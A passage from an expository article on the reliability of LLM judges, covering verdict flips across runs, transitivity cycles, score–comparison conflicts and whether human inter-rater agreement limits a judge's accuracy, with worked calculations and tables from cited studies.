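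Absolute scores were unstable too, so switching from comparison to scoring does not avoid the problem. A single score from 1 to 10 had a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points, several times the average gap between the paired answers.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, examined how flips affect the leaderboard. Four judges evaluated ten models on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, ten times each, at temperature zero and with the judge versions fixed. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a flip rate of 4.9% on Arena-Hard and 5.3% on AlpacaEval. All the flips came from roughly one comparison in eight, and the flip rate among those comparisons was about 40%. On MT-Bench, where the judge scored answers one at a time, the lead between two models changed at a similar rate, 5.4% on opening questions.

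Whether flips spoil a ranking depends on the judge, and a developer can find out only by repeating the evaluation. Gemini's flips hardly affected the ranking it produced. The group of leading models was the same in all ten runs, and no model went from beating the anchor to losing to it, although neighbours in the middle of the ranking sometimes swapped places. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. With Sonnet 4.5 or 4.6 as the judge, about half of all pairs of runs differed in their top three or top five.

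### Cycles

Cycles are a more basic objection, because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that they don't exist. Xu, Ruis and colleagues looked for them in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and 20 models. They had GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo each judge every pair of answers twice in each order, averaged the four probabilities, and counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

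For three models and one prompt, a violation is a set of verdicts that fits no ranking. It is either a full cycle or a contradiction involving a tie, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. The table shows the percentage of prompts with a violation, first with the tie rule and then without it. Without the rule, nearly all the remaining violations are full cycles.

| The three models | GPT-4 Turbo, ties | GPT-4 Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5, ties | GPT-3.5, no ties |
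|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| Best far ahead, others close | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
| Best two close, third far behind | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
| All close | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

Full cycles were rare for both judges, and most of GPT-4 Turbo's violations occurred when the models were closely matched. Position bias accounted for nearly all of these. In the closest group, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences stayed the same each time the answers were swapped on 217 prompts, and only 1 of those prompts had a violation, compared with 67 of the other 588.

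A judge's verdicts can be transitive and still be poor. A judge that always picks the longer answer, for example, never produces a cycle. Xu and colleagues suspect that a similar effect explains GPT-3.5's low figures without ties. The model was so biased towards one position that averaging the two orders left most verdicts near 50%, where other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, could decide them consistently.

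Xu and colleagues also devised a measure that detects smaller departures from transitivity. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula to predict each win rate among three models from the other two, then calculates the distance between the predicted and actual rates. For example, GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

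Such deviations can change a ranking that uses a single anchor. GPT-4o ranked above GPT-4 Turbo by 68% to 67% with Llama 3 70B as the anchor, but the order reversed with Claude 3 Opus. When each of the 20 models served as the anchor in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. These figures make the differences seem larger than they are, because when two neighbours trade places, both count as having moved. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had split their direct comparisons evenly, so neither order was clearly wrong.

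Across all 805 prompts, the averaged win rates contained no cycles. When the researchers used a single verdict per pair in random order, one cycle appeared, in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5 72B. Averaging over orders and repeats had removed it.

The researchers then compared every pair of models in a round-robin tournament and ranked them with a Bradley–Terry model. Kendall's tau with Chatbot Arena's human ranking rose from 0.632 to 0.684. For 20 models, that is a drop from 35 to 30 pairs in the wrong order, out of 190. The improvement is modest for about ten times as many comparisons. A tournament that matches each new model with opponents of similar strength did almost as well with about five opponents per new model instead of 20.

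Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a cycle, but they consider it adequate because cycles between whole models were so rare. Qian and colleagues found that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to a single judge's comparisons usually gave a better ranking than averaging the judge's probabilities, even though those judges sometimes produced cycles. The main exception was Llama 3.2 3B, whose preferences were close to random on some qualities.

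A cycle can appear even when every rater is consistent. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives the classic example of three raters who rank three items a–b–c, b–c–a and c–a–b. Each rater's ranking is transitive, but a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two votes to one. A jury of LLM judges with different priorities can produce cycles in the same way.

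### Scores that contradict comparisons

A judge can also give one answer a higher score and then prefer the other in a direct comparison. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) measured how often a judge's scores from 1 to 5 failed to match its own comparisons. It also checked sets of four answers for violations of transitivity. Its standard method for comparisons was the usual one of comparing each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped.

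To fix the scores, they use a 100-point scale with probability-weighted averages. For comparisons, they add up the judge's probabilities from both orders and choose the outcome with the highest total. Suppose the judge gives A 55%, B 35% and a tie 10% in one order, and A 40%, B 50% and a tie 10% in the other. The standard method records a tie because the two verdicts conflict. The new method picks A because the totals are 95 for A, 85 for B and 20 for a tie.

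The table shows percentages before and after these changes. The last two columns give the share of comparisons that matched the human-checked verdict.

| Judge | Score conflicts, before | Score conflicts, after | Violations in sets of four, before | Violations in sets of four, after | Correct, before | Correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7 | 29.2 | 32.4 | 8.1 | 72.1 | 78.9 |
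| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 3.8 | 75.7 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 1.9 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4o | 28.0 | 22.6 | 11.7 | 2.8 | 78.7 | 81.5 |

The conflict rates overstate how often a judge contradicts itself. Wang, Song and colleagues count a conflict when a judge scores two answers 4 and then names one the winner, but the judge may have detected a difference too small for a five-point scale. The rates that remain after the change are harder to explain by rounding.

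Most violations of transitivity came from ties. Suppose three answers have qualities of 6.0, 6.4 and 6.8, and the judge can't detect differences below 0.5. It will call the first two equal and the last two equal, but prefer the third to the first. These verdicts violate transitivity, yet each is reasonable for a judge with limited precision. Consistency and accuracy were only loosely connected in the results for Llama 3.1 70B. Its violations fell by almost three quarters, while its accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point.

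### Why a flip on a close pair costs little

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) turn this observation into a general defence of inconsistent judges. They argue that the usual consistency statistics count every pair equally, even though most contradictions come from pairs of items similar in quality, where they do the least damage to a ranking.

Their argument starts from the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the observed verdicts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if Δ is the gap in strength between two items, the stronger one wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)) and loses with probability 1/(1 + exp(Δ)). Reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities:

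ln[1/(1 + exp(−Δ))] − ln[1/(1 + exp(Δ))] = ln[(1 + exp(Δ))/(1 + exp(−Δ))] = ln[exp(Δ)] = Δ

The cost of a flip is thus exactly the gap. The table works this out for a close pair and a distant one.

| Gap | Chance that the stronger item wins | Log-likelihood if it wins | Log-likelihood if it loses | Cost of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | −0.644 | −0.744 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 95.3% | −0.049 | −3.049 | 3 |

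One flip at a gap of 3 carries the same penalty as 30 flips at a gap of 0.1. Under the model, the weaker item in the close pair should win almost half the time, so a flip there is no evidence of a bad judge. A flip on the distant pair probably means the judge made a real mistake.

The calculation shows how badly a flip fits the estimated strengths, but not how far it moves the ranking. When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks items by their number of wins, and a flip transfers one win however far apart the two items are in strength. The defence therefore also requires errors on close pairs to cancel out. Random errors do, because an item gains about as many wins from them as it loses, and the most likely damage is that two neighbours swap places. Errors on distant pairs go in one direction, because they can only take wins away from a strong item that should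 win nearly all of these comparisons.

A simulation by Brocai and Becker supports this. They created artificial judges that all agreed with the human verdict on exactly 60% of pairs but erred on different pairs. The rankings got worse as more of the errors fell on distant pairs. The differences between the rankings shrank when the judges agreed with people more often.

They then tested six small judges on two sets of 200 texts. In CLEAR, teachers had compared school texts by how easy they are to understand. In ASAP 2.0, raters had scored student essays from 1 to 6. A judge was consistent on a pair if it chose the same text after the two swapped places, so the study measures sensitivity to order rather than change between identical runs. The table gives each judge's consistency on CLEAR in per cent, for all pairs and for the quarters with the smallest and largest gaps in the human ranking.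 It also gives the Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking and the teachers'.

| Judge | All pairs | Closest quarter | Most distant quarter | Correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78 | 72 | 90 | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80 | 66 | 96 | 0.825 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 79 | 70 | 92 | 0.755 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84 | 73 | 97 | 0.788 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22 | 9 | 46 | 0.676 |
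| Gemma 3 12B | 76 | 57 | 96 | 0.830 |

Gemma 3 4B reversed its choice on most pairs, but its ranking was almost as good as that of GPT-5.4 nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs. Gemma 3 12B had the best ranking and the second-lowest overall consistency.

Over both datasets, consistency on distant pairs had a correlation of 0.897 with the accuracy of the ranking, which suggests that it is a good test of a judge. The correlations for consistency on all pairs (0.559) and on close pairs (0.245) were not statistically significant. But with only 12 data points, from six judges used twice, these results don't show that the other two measures are worthless. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.559 correlation runs from about 0 to 0.86, so consistency on all pairs may still be a useful guide.

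### Close rivals and shared bias

The defence is weakest at the top of a leaderboard, which attracts the most attention. If the five best models are nearly tied, every comparison among them is a close pair, and the errors that Brocai and Becker say do little harm decide which model ranks first. They concede that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and when leading models perform alike.

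Random error on close pairs still averages out, but slowly. By the formula used earlier for the number of prompts, detecting a gap of 0.1 takes about 2,500 independent comparisons, while a gap of 3 takes about five. These comparisons need new prompts, because repeating the same ones reduces only the judge's own randomness. In Ayyagari's data, Gemini could not reliably separate four to six of the nine neighbouring pairs on a ten-model leaderboard, mainly because the benchmarks had too few prompts, and a perfectly repeatable judge would have had the same difficulty.

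Bias does not average out. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers and the judge prefers that model 60% of the time. After 100 comparisons, its win rate will be about 60%, give or take 5 points. After 10,000, it will still be about 60%, give or take half a point, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model will give a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, with a narrow confidence interval. Brocai and Becker say that a judge that falls back on length only for close pairs is much better than one that does so for distant pairs. That is true for a ranking of 200 varied essays, but among nearly tied models, length could determine the whole order.

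In Xu and colleagues' results, correcting for answer length, a known bias, improved agreement with Chatbot Arena's ranking much more than adding comparisons to smooth out contradictions. With one anchor and no corrections, 35 of the 190 pairs of models were in a different order from Chatbot Arena's. The round-robin tournament reduced this to 30, correcting the single-anchor ranking for length reduced it to 17, and doing both reduced it to 13.

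A judge that reproduces its own ranking may still disagree with other judges. Ayyagari tested 15 pairs of models with an expected order, such as a newer version above an older one. Twelve pairs came out in the expected order in every run with Gemini as the judge, but only eight did so with every judge that evaluated them. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and the two Sonnet judges put 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders, although a length limit that cut off some answers may have affected this.

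### Which checks are worth running

The most informative check is whether the judge gets easy pairs right in both orders. Brocai and Becker used human rankings to find such pairs. A developer without human rankings can create easy pairs, for example by pairing a good answer with a copy that contains a serious error. Failing on these pairs is a reason to reject a judge, but a low consistency rate over all pairs is not.

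Apart from the double check for position bias, repeats are most useful on pairs where the verdict changes between runs. Yagubyan suggests 5 to 10 runs to find these pairs and 20 to 50 on the ones that remain uncertain. Ayyagari recommends running the whole evaluation at least five times and asks that leaderboards show which neighbouring ranks are too close to distinguish. The margin of error should account for both the judge's randomness and the choice of prompts.

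Counting cycles is an easy additional test, but it measures something different from repeating the evaluation. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small models compare homeless households by their need for housing and emergency patients by urgency. Qwen2.5 7B gave the most stable rankings from run to run on all four datasets, but its comparisons were the least transitive on three of them. Llama 3 8B's comparisons were the most transitive on all four.

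Their test needs about 30 items and all 435 comparisons between them. If item i wins s_i comparisons, the number of cycles of three among n items is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2

Suppose five items win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. There are ten possible groups of three. In 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 of them, one item beats both others, so the remaining two groups form cycles. Five items can produce at most five cycles, so the consistency is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. A low value suggests that the judge has no stable order or is guessing on many pairs.

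Repeating judgments and counting cycles can't detect a bias that the judge applies every time, as Pokharel and colleagues point out for their own measures. To find such a bias, a developer needs an outside comparison and can run a second judge from another model family, check whether the ranking changes after a correction for length, or have people judge a sample of the close pairs.

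## Is human agreement an upper limit for a judge?

People who check a judge's verdicts do not fully agree with each other, and this limits how well any judge can match their ratings. The limit is usually higher than the raters' agreement with each other, but many researchers treat the two as the same. They say that if people agree with each other on 80% of items, a judge can't agree with people on more than 80%. Others reply that machines have often exceeded this supposed limit. Under certain assumptions, a short calculation gives the actual limit.

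### The case for a limit

Suppose two teachers mark 100 essays as pass or fail and give different verdicts on 18 of them. On those 18, a judge that agrees with one teacher must disagree with the other. If those essays are borderline, there may be no correct verdict for a better judge to find, and the teachers might decide differently a week later. Supporters of the limit conclude that the most anyone can ask of a judge is to agree with each teacher as often as the teachers agree with each other.

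On this view, a judge that exceeds the teachers' agreement is not more correct, because only the teachers' verdicts define what is correct. It may reproduce the most common opinion and miss what people disagree about. A second, practical argument is that a developer loses nothing by replacing one of the teachers with a judge as long as agreement stays the same.

The best-known example is MT-Bench, from 2023. Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen raters, one from each group being compared, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. The table shows agreement as a percentage for opening and follow-up questions.

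| Who is compared | Opening, with ties | Opening, without ties | Follow-up, with ties | Follow-up, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 63 | 81 | 67 | 82 |
| GPT-4 comparing answers, and a person | 66 | 85 | 66 | 85 |
| GPT-4 scoring answers, and a person | 60 | 85 | 59 | 84 |

Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other, and the study concluded that strong judges had reached the human level. On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with people in 85% of 859 votes, and people agreed with each other in 81% of 479. Even if all the votes were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 15 times, so the lead is not very secure. When ties counted and GPT-4 scored the answers separately, its agreement with people was 3 to 8 percentage points lower than people's agreement with each other.

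A later analysis of the same benchmark, Haldar and Hockenmaier's *Rating Roulette* (2025), reports that human raters agreed with each other on 82.7% of verdicts, while GPT-4 agreed with them on only 67.1% and Qwen 3, the best of four judges, on 71.9%. The human and GPT-4 figures may not be comparable, because the first is close to Zheng and colleagues' value without ties and the second is close to their value with ties. Krippendorff's alpha shows a smaller gap, with 0.478 between people, 0.396 for GPT-4 and 0.426 for Qwen 3. Norman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.506 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is higher than the human value, though the two studies may have prepared the votes differently.

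*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses human agreement as the standard for a benchmark. Three experts compared each of 1,994 answers to factual questions with a reference answer, giving 1 if it fully addressed the question, 0.5 if it partly did and 0 if it failed. The average kappa between two experts was 0.801. Then 54 models did the same task. Of these, 36 reached the required correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score, and they were then labelled according to their kappa with the experts.

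The label depends on a z-score:

z = (κ_judge − μ_human)/σ_human

Here κ_judge is the judge's average kappa with the three experts, μ_human is the average kappa of the three pairs of experts, and σ_human is the standard deviation of those three values. If the pairs have kappas of 0.76, 0.78 and 0.80, the mean is 0.78 and the standard deviation is about 0.016. A judge with a kappa of 0.79 then has a z-score of about 0.6, and one with 0.80 has about 1.2.

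Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if its z-score is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1. Of the 36 models, 23 were human-like and 4 were super-consistent. "Super-consistent" means that the judge agrees with the experts more than they agree with each other, not that it repeats its own verdicts reliably, which the study did not measure.

The differences behind the labels are small. The four super-consistent judges, led by Mixtral 8x22B, had kappas of 0.804 to 0.813, compared with 0.801 for the experts. GPT-4.5 counted as human-like with a kappa of 0.806, while Bagel 34B counted as super-consistent with 0.804, because the researchers recalculated the human baseline for each judge's group. If the cut-off were 1.5 instead of 1, no judge would be super-consistent. The judges also had an advantage, because each judge's score was averaged over two prompts, while each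 expert gave a single rating. Mixtral 8x22B had also written some of the answers being scored.

Han and colleagues offer two interpretations of a super-consistent judge. It may identify the correct score more reliably than any one expert, or it may ignore subtleties that lead experts to disagree for good reasons. They say they cannot tell from their benchmark which interpretation is right.

An LLM judge came close to human agreement on long professional tasks but did not reach it. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, experts compare a model's work, such as a report or a spreadsheet, with that of a human professional. A verdict is 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if they prefer the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two verdicts, so a tie and a win count as half agreement. Average agreement was 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between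 an expert and an automated grader based on GPT-5.

The grader therefore reached 93% of the experts' agreement, but this figure is flattering because two graders who picked winners at random would agree half of the time. The automated grader's agreement was 15.7 points above that level and the experts' was 20.8 points above it, so the grader's margin over chance was about three quarters of the experts'. The grader also agreed less well with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models, which may reflect a preference for outputs like its own. OpenAI offers it as a cheaper stand-in but does not consider it a full substitute for experts, who needed 109 minutes on average to assess a model's work.

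### Machines that exceeded human agreement

Boguslav and Cohen found in 2017 that 20 systems, described in six papers, had exceeded human agreement, which would be impossible if it were a true upper limit. The systems' tasks ranged from finding medical terms in clinical notes to detecting lies. Boguslav and Cohen also looked for evidence supporting the limit, with help from a professional literature search service, and found none.

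*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) lists later research papers, university lectures and textbook slides that still repeat the belief that human agreement is an upper limit. It also describes how this belief can waste money. In 2015, researchers stopped using older collections of word-similarity ratings because models had reached the level of human agreement on them, and paid for a new collection, SimLex-999. If models could still have improved on the older collections, some of that expense was unnecessary.

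Richie and colleagues then used simulations to show how a model can agree with people more than people agree with each other. In the first, two simulated annotators label items as positive or negative. Each item has a value x, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each annotator independently labels it positive with probability

P(positive) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

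An item with a value of 2 gets a positive label 88% of the time, and one with a value of 0 half the time. The two annotators each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and a simple statistical model learned from all the labels. The annotators and the model then labelled 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, the annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.16, while the model's kappa with them was about 0.35.

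The model did better than the annotators because it always gave the more likely label, while they sometimes gave the other one. It had no information that they lacked. Suppose each annotator labels an item positive 70% of the time. Two annotators agree on it with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. A model that always labels it positive agrees with each of them 70% of the time. Always giving the more likely label leads to higher agreement on every item where annotators are neither certain nor evenly split.

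In repetitions where the annotators agreed more with each other, the model usually agreed with them more too, with a correlation of 0.48. Richie and colleagues suspect that this is one reason people still believe human agreement is an upper limit. Low agreement among annotators does predict low agreement between them and a model, but the model can still agree with the annotators more than they agree with each other.

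Older research on expert judgment supports this. By 1970, psychologists had found that a simple formula trained to imitate experts' predictions could be more accurate than the experts, presumably because it applied their rules more consistently.

A second set of simulations shows when a model fails to exceed human agreement. Richie and colleagues tested 54 combinations of four settings: how differently the annotators set their thresholds, how consistently each annotator applied them, how much the labels depended on a second factor that the model could not see, and whether the model gave its most likely label or picked labels at random like a person. They measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of positive labels that are right with the share of positive items found.

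The model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other in 46 of the 54 combinations. In the other eight, the model had no access to the second factor, and in seven of those it also picked its labels at random. In the eighth, the annotators had identical thresholds and applied them very consistently, which left little random error for the model to remove. Differences between the annotators' thresholds helped the model, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other.

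LLM judges can fail in both of these ways, since their verdicts vary from run to run and they can miss things that people see. OpenAI's grader for GDPval had no internet access, could run only Python code and struggled with sounds other than speech. OpenAI left out 12 of 220 tasks for such reasons, but milder versions of these problems may have affected other tasks. An LLM judge also usually gets a prompt and no training on the raters' labels, so it has less chance than the simulated model to learn a compromise between the raters.

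### Where the limit lies

The two teachers who disagreed on 18 of 100 essays agreed with each other 82% of the time, but a judge's average agreement with them can reach 91%. The judge can match both teachers on the 82 essays where they agree and one teacher on each of the other 18, which gives (82 + 82 + 18)/200. No judge can exceed 91%, because it can't match both teachers on an essay where they disagree.

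A judge that knows nothing about the teachers except that they make mistakes can get almost that far. Suppose every essay really does deserve either a pass or a fail, and each teacher gives the right verdict 90% of the time. Their errors are independent, so one teacher's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A perfect judge agrees with a teacher whenever that teacher is right, which is 90% of the time. If three teachers mark every essay and the majority decides, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

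0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

The perfect judge therefore agrees with the majority 97% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for less accurate raters.

| Accuracy of each rater | Two raters agree | Perfect judge agrees with one rater | Perfect judge agrees with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 65% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 78% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 90% |
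| 90% | 82% | 90% | 97% |

Under these assumptions, a judge that agrees with a rater as often as two raters agree is as accurate as one rater. Human agreement is therefore a useful standard for deciding whether a judge can replace a person, but a judge can exceed it. Reported agreement also depends on whether a study compares the judge with single raters or with their majority vote. Agreement of 85% with a majority vote is weaker evidence of a judge's accuracy than 85% agreement with individual raters.

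The calculation also works in reverse, from agreement to accuracy. If a is the accuracy of a rater and j that of the judge, two raters agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², and the judge agrees with a rater with probability ja + (1 − j)(1 − a). On MT-Bench's opening questions, excluding ties, people agreed 81% of the time, which implies an accuracy of 89% for one person. GPT-4's 85% agreement with people then implies an accuracy of 94%. For GDPval, ignoring ties, the implied accuracy is 82% for the experts and 74% for the automated grader, so a 5-point gap in agreement corresponds to a gap of about 8 points in accuracy.

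These estimates rely on the assumptions that all items are equally hard and all disagreements are mistakes. Some disagreements do look like mistakes. When raters on MT-Bench disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its verdict. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. But a fluent explanation can also persuade people who were right, so these figures do not measure how often GPT-4 was correct.

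*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) makes the argument with weaker assumptions. Suppose raters have an average accuracy of a, and one rater being right does not make another less likely to be right. Two raters are then both right with a probability of at least a². Raters who are both right always agree, so agreement is at least a², and average accuracy is at most the square root of agreement. For the teachers, this limit is √0.82, or 91%, slightly above their actual accuracy of 90%.

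A second result gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy. It assumes that when the pooled label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right label as any particular wrong one. The model's true accuracy is then at least as high as its agreement with the pooled labels. If that agreement exceeds the square root of the raters' agreement, the model must be more accurate than the average rater, even though the correct labels are unknown.

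Xu, Walder and Xu applied this test to language models of the time. On SNLI, a set of 10,000 test items in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the average rater could be at most 87.9% accurate, or 90.4% by a more cautious formula. A model called SemBERT agreed with the pooled labels 91.9% of the time, so it was almost certainly more accurate than the average rater if the assumptions hold. When film reviews were classified into two categories, the best model's 97.1% also exceeded the limits of 93.9% and 96.0%, but with only 1,821 test items the guaranteed confidence was 62%. When the reviews had five possible labels, the best model's 59.1% was below the human limit of 66.0%. This result is inconclusive, because 66.0% is the maximum for the average rater's accuracy and 59.1% is the minimum for the model's.

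They checked their assumptions on two tasks with known answers, in which ten people each named the most common colour or shape in 100 pictures. The assumptions held on both. They recommend collecting a small set of known answers for any new task, since the assumptions might not hold for different raters or questions.

### The limit for correlations with reviewers

The same reasoning applies to scores. In Huang and Zhou's study of ICLR 2025 submissions, *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, the intraclass correlation of a single reviewer's score was 0.327 when withdrawn papers were excluded. This means 67.3% of the variation came from the reviewers rather than the papers.

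Averaging several reviewers leaves the differences between papers unchanged but makes the reviewers' errors partly cancel. With k reviewers, the variation due to error falls to 1/k of its original size. An ICLR paper had 4.05 reviewers on average, so the error falls from 0.673 to 0.673/4.05, or 0.166. The share of variation in the average score that comes from the papers is then 0.327/(0.327 + 0.166), or 0.663. The Spearman–Brown formula expresses the same calculation, with r for the single-reviewer value:

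R = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r) = (4.05 × 0.327)/(1 + 3.05 × 0.327) = 0.663

A perfect judge would give every paper its true score, but would still not match the reviewers' scores exactly, because those scores contain errors. Its correlation with a set of scores is the square root of the share of their variation that comes from differences between papers. That correlation is √0.327, or 0.57, for one reviewer's scores and √0.663, or 0.81, for the average of all reviewers. Statisticians use the term "attenuation" for this weakening of a correlation by random error.

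A human reviewer falls well short of that limit, because errors in both the reviewer's score and the average of the other reviewers' scores lower the correlation between them. That average includes about 3.05 reviewers, which gives it a reliability of 0.597 by the Spearman–Brown formula. A single reviewer's reliability is 0.327, so the expected correlation is √0.327 × √0.597, or 0.44. Huang and Zhou measured 0.445 directly.

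| Comparison | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| One reviewer and another reviewer | 0.33 |
| One reviewer and the average of the others | 0.44 |
| A perfect judge and one reviewer | 0.57 |
| A perfect judge and the average of all reviewers | 0.81 |

A researcher who took human agreement as the limit might therefore settle for 0.33 or 0.44, when a perfect judge could reach 0.81. A perfect judge could score even higher with more reviewers, though by the same formula it would take about 19 per paper to reach 0.95.

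GPT-4o-mini fell far short of all these limits. On all the submissions, the scores from its best method had a correlation of 0.204 with the average reviewer score. That is 46% of the correlation one human reviewer achieved and 25% of what a perfect judge could achieve. Dividing by the perfect judge's correlation, known as correction for attenuation, gives an estimated correlation of 0.25 between GPT-4o-mini's scores and the true scores.

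The judge's own random error explains only part of the shortfall. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same papers three times, the intraclass correlation of a single run was 0.417. The average of three runs, which produced the 0.204, should have a reliability of about 0.68. Correcting for this error as well raises the estimate from 0.25 to about 0.30. Even with unlimited runs and unlimited reviewers, this judge would have missed most of what reviewers thought distinguished good papers from bad ones.

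### Why the limit depends on the sample

Huang and Zhou also report a much higher limit of 0.951 for their sample of 232 papers. It is higher because the sample contained a larger share of very good and very bad papers, not because the reviewers were more careful with them. Most ICLR papers get middling scores, and an error of one point can easily reverse the order of a 5 and a 6 but seldom reverses the order of a 2 and an 8.

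A short calculation reproduces the figure. Across all submissions, the average scores had a standard deviation of 1.16, so their variance was 1.16², or about 1.35. If 33.7% of that came from error, the error variance was about 0.45. In the sample of 232, the standard deviation was 2.16 and the variance 4.67. If the error variance was still 0.45, error accounted for 0.45/4.67, or about 10%, of the variance. The square root of the remaining 90% is 0.95.

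This limit is probably a little too high. The researchers chose papers by their observed scores, and papers with very high or low averages have often had unusually generous or harsh reviewers, so errors are larger in this sample than in a random one. A standard correction for this selection gives a limit of about 0.93, assuming that a paper's likely true score rises linearly with its observed score.

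The limit therefore depends on the set of items as well as on the raters. The wider spread also makes the judge's task easier, so dividing results by the limit does not make them comparable across samples. GPT-4o-mini's direct ratings reached 44% of the limit on the 232 papers but 25% on the full set, although the 25% comes from averaging three runs and the 44% from one.

Comparisons show the same effect. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models had similar win rates, and nearly 100% of the time when their win rates were far apart. In GDPval, experts agreed most with each other, and the grader agreed most with the experts, on weak models, whose work was easy to distinguish from a professional's. A judge can seem to have reached human level because the study contains many easy pairs. As models improve, close pairs become more common, so human agreement on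 a benchmark has to be measured again.

### Errors that raters share

All these calculations assume that each item has one true verdict or score, and most assume that the raters' errors are independent. But raters often make the same mistakes, such as preferring a long, confident answer to a short, correct one. Shared errors raise human agreement without making anyone more accurate, and they can cause a perfect judge to agree with the raters less often than the raters agree with each other.

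Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers. On 80 ordinary pairs, each rater picks the better answer 90% of the time. The other 20 are misleading because the worse answer looks more impressive, and each rater picks it 90% of the time. Two raters agree 82% of the time on each kind of pair, as before, so their agreement rate doesn't show that they are usually wrong on the misleading pairs. The table compares a rater with a judge that always picks the better answer and a judge that always picks the answer most raters prefer.

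| | Agreement with a rater | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 82% | 74% |
| Judge that picks the better answer | 74% | 100% |
| Judge that picks what most raters prefer | 90% | 80% |

The perfect judge now agrees with a rater less often than another rater does, while the judge that shares the raters' weakness agrees more often. A developer who selected the judge with the highest agreement would pick the wrong one. Comparing the judges with the majority vote of three raters would not help, because the biased judge would agree with the majority 97% of the time and the perfect judge only 78%.

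The estimate of accuracy from agreement fails in the same way. It gives 90% for raters who agree 82% of the time, when their true accuracy is 74%. The minimum derived by Xu, Walder and Xu also fails, because it relies on the assumption that a model does not tend to choose the same wrong labels as the raters. It would put the biased judge's accuracy at 97% or more, when it is really 80%.

This also limits what the ICLR figures can show. The correlation of 0.445 between one reviewer and the others is almost exactly the predicted 0.44, but the match does not show that the reviewers' errors were independent. If they all favour fashionable topics, that preference is included in the intraclass correlation as a real difference between papers, and the prediction comes out the same. The "true score" in these calculations is whatever the reviewers have in common, including their shared prejudices.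 A judge with a correlation of 0.81 would match that common opinion perfectly, even if it was wrong.

Similar doubts apply to MT-Bench. Chen and colleagues found that predictors that saw only the surface form of the answers reproduced about two thirds of its human votes. GPT-4 may therefore have exceeded human agreement partly by responding more consistently to the same surface features that influence people, so its estimated accuracy of 94% could be far too high.

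Detecting an error that raters share requires outside evidence, such as questions with known answers or specialists who can check the content, because more raters of the same kind would make the same error. Han and colleagues propose testing super-consistent judges on items with an unambiguous correct answer to see whether the judges' high agreement goes along with higher accuracy.

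## When no single rating is correct

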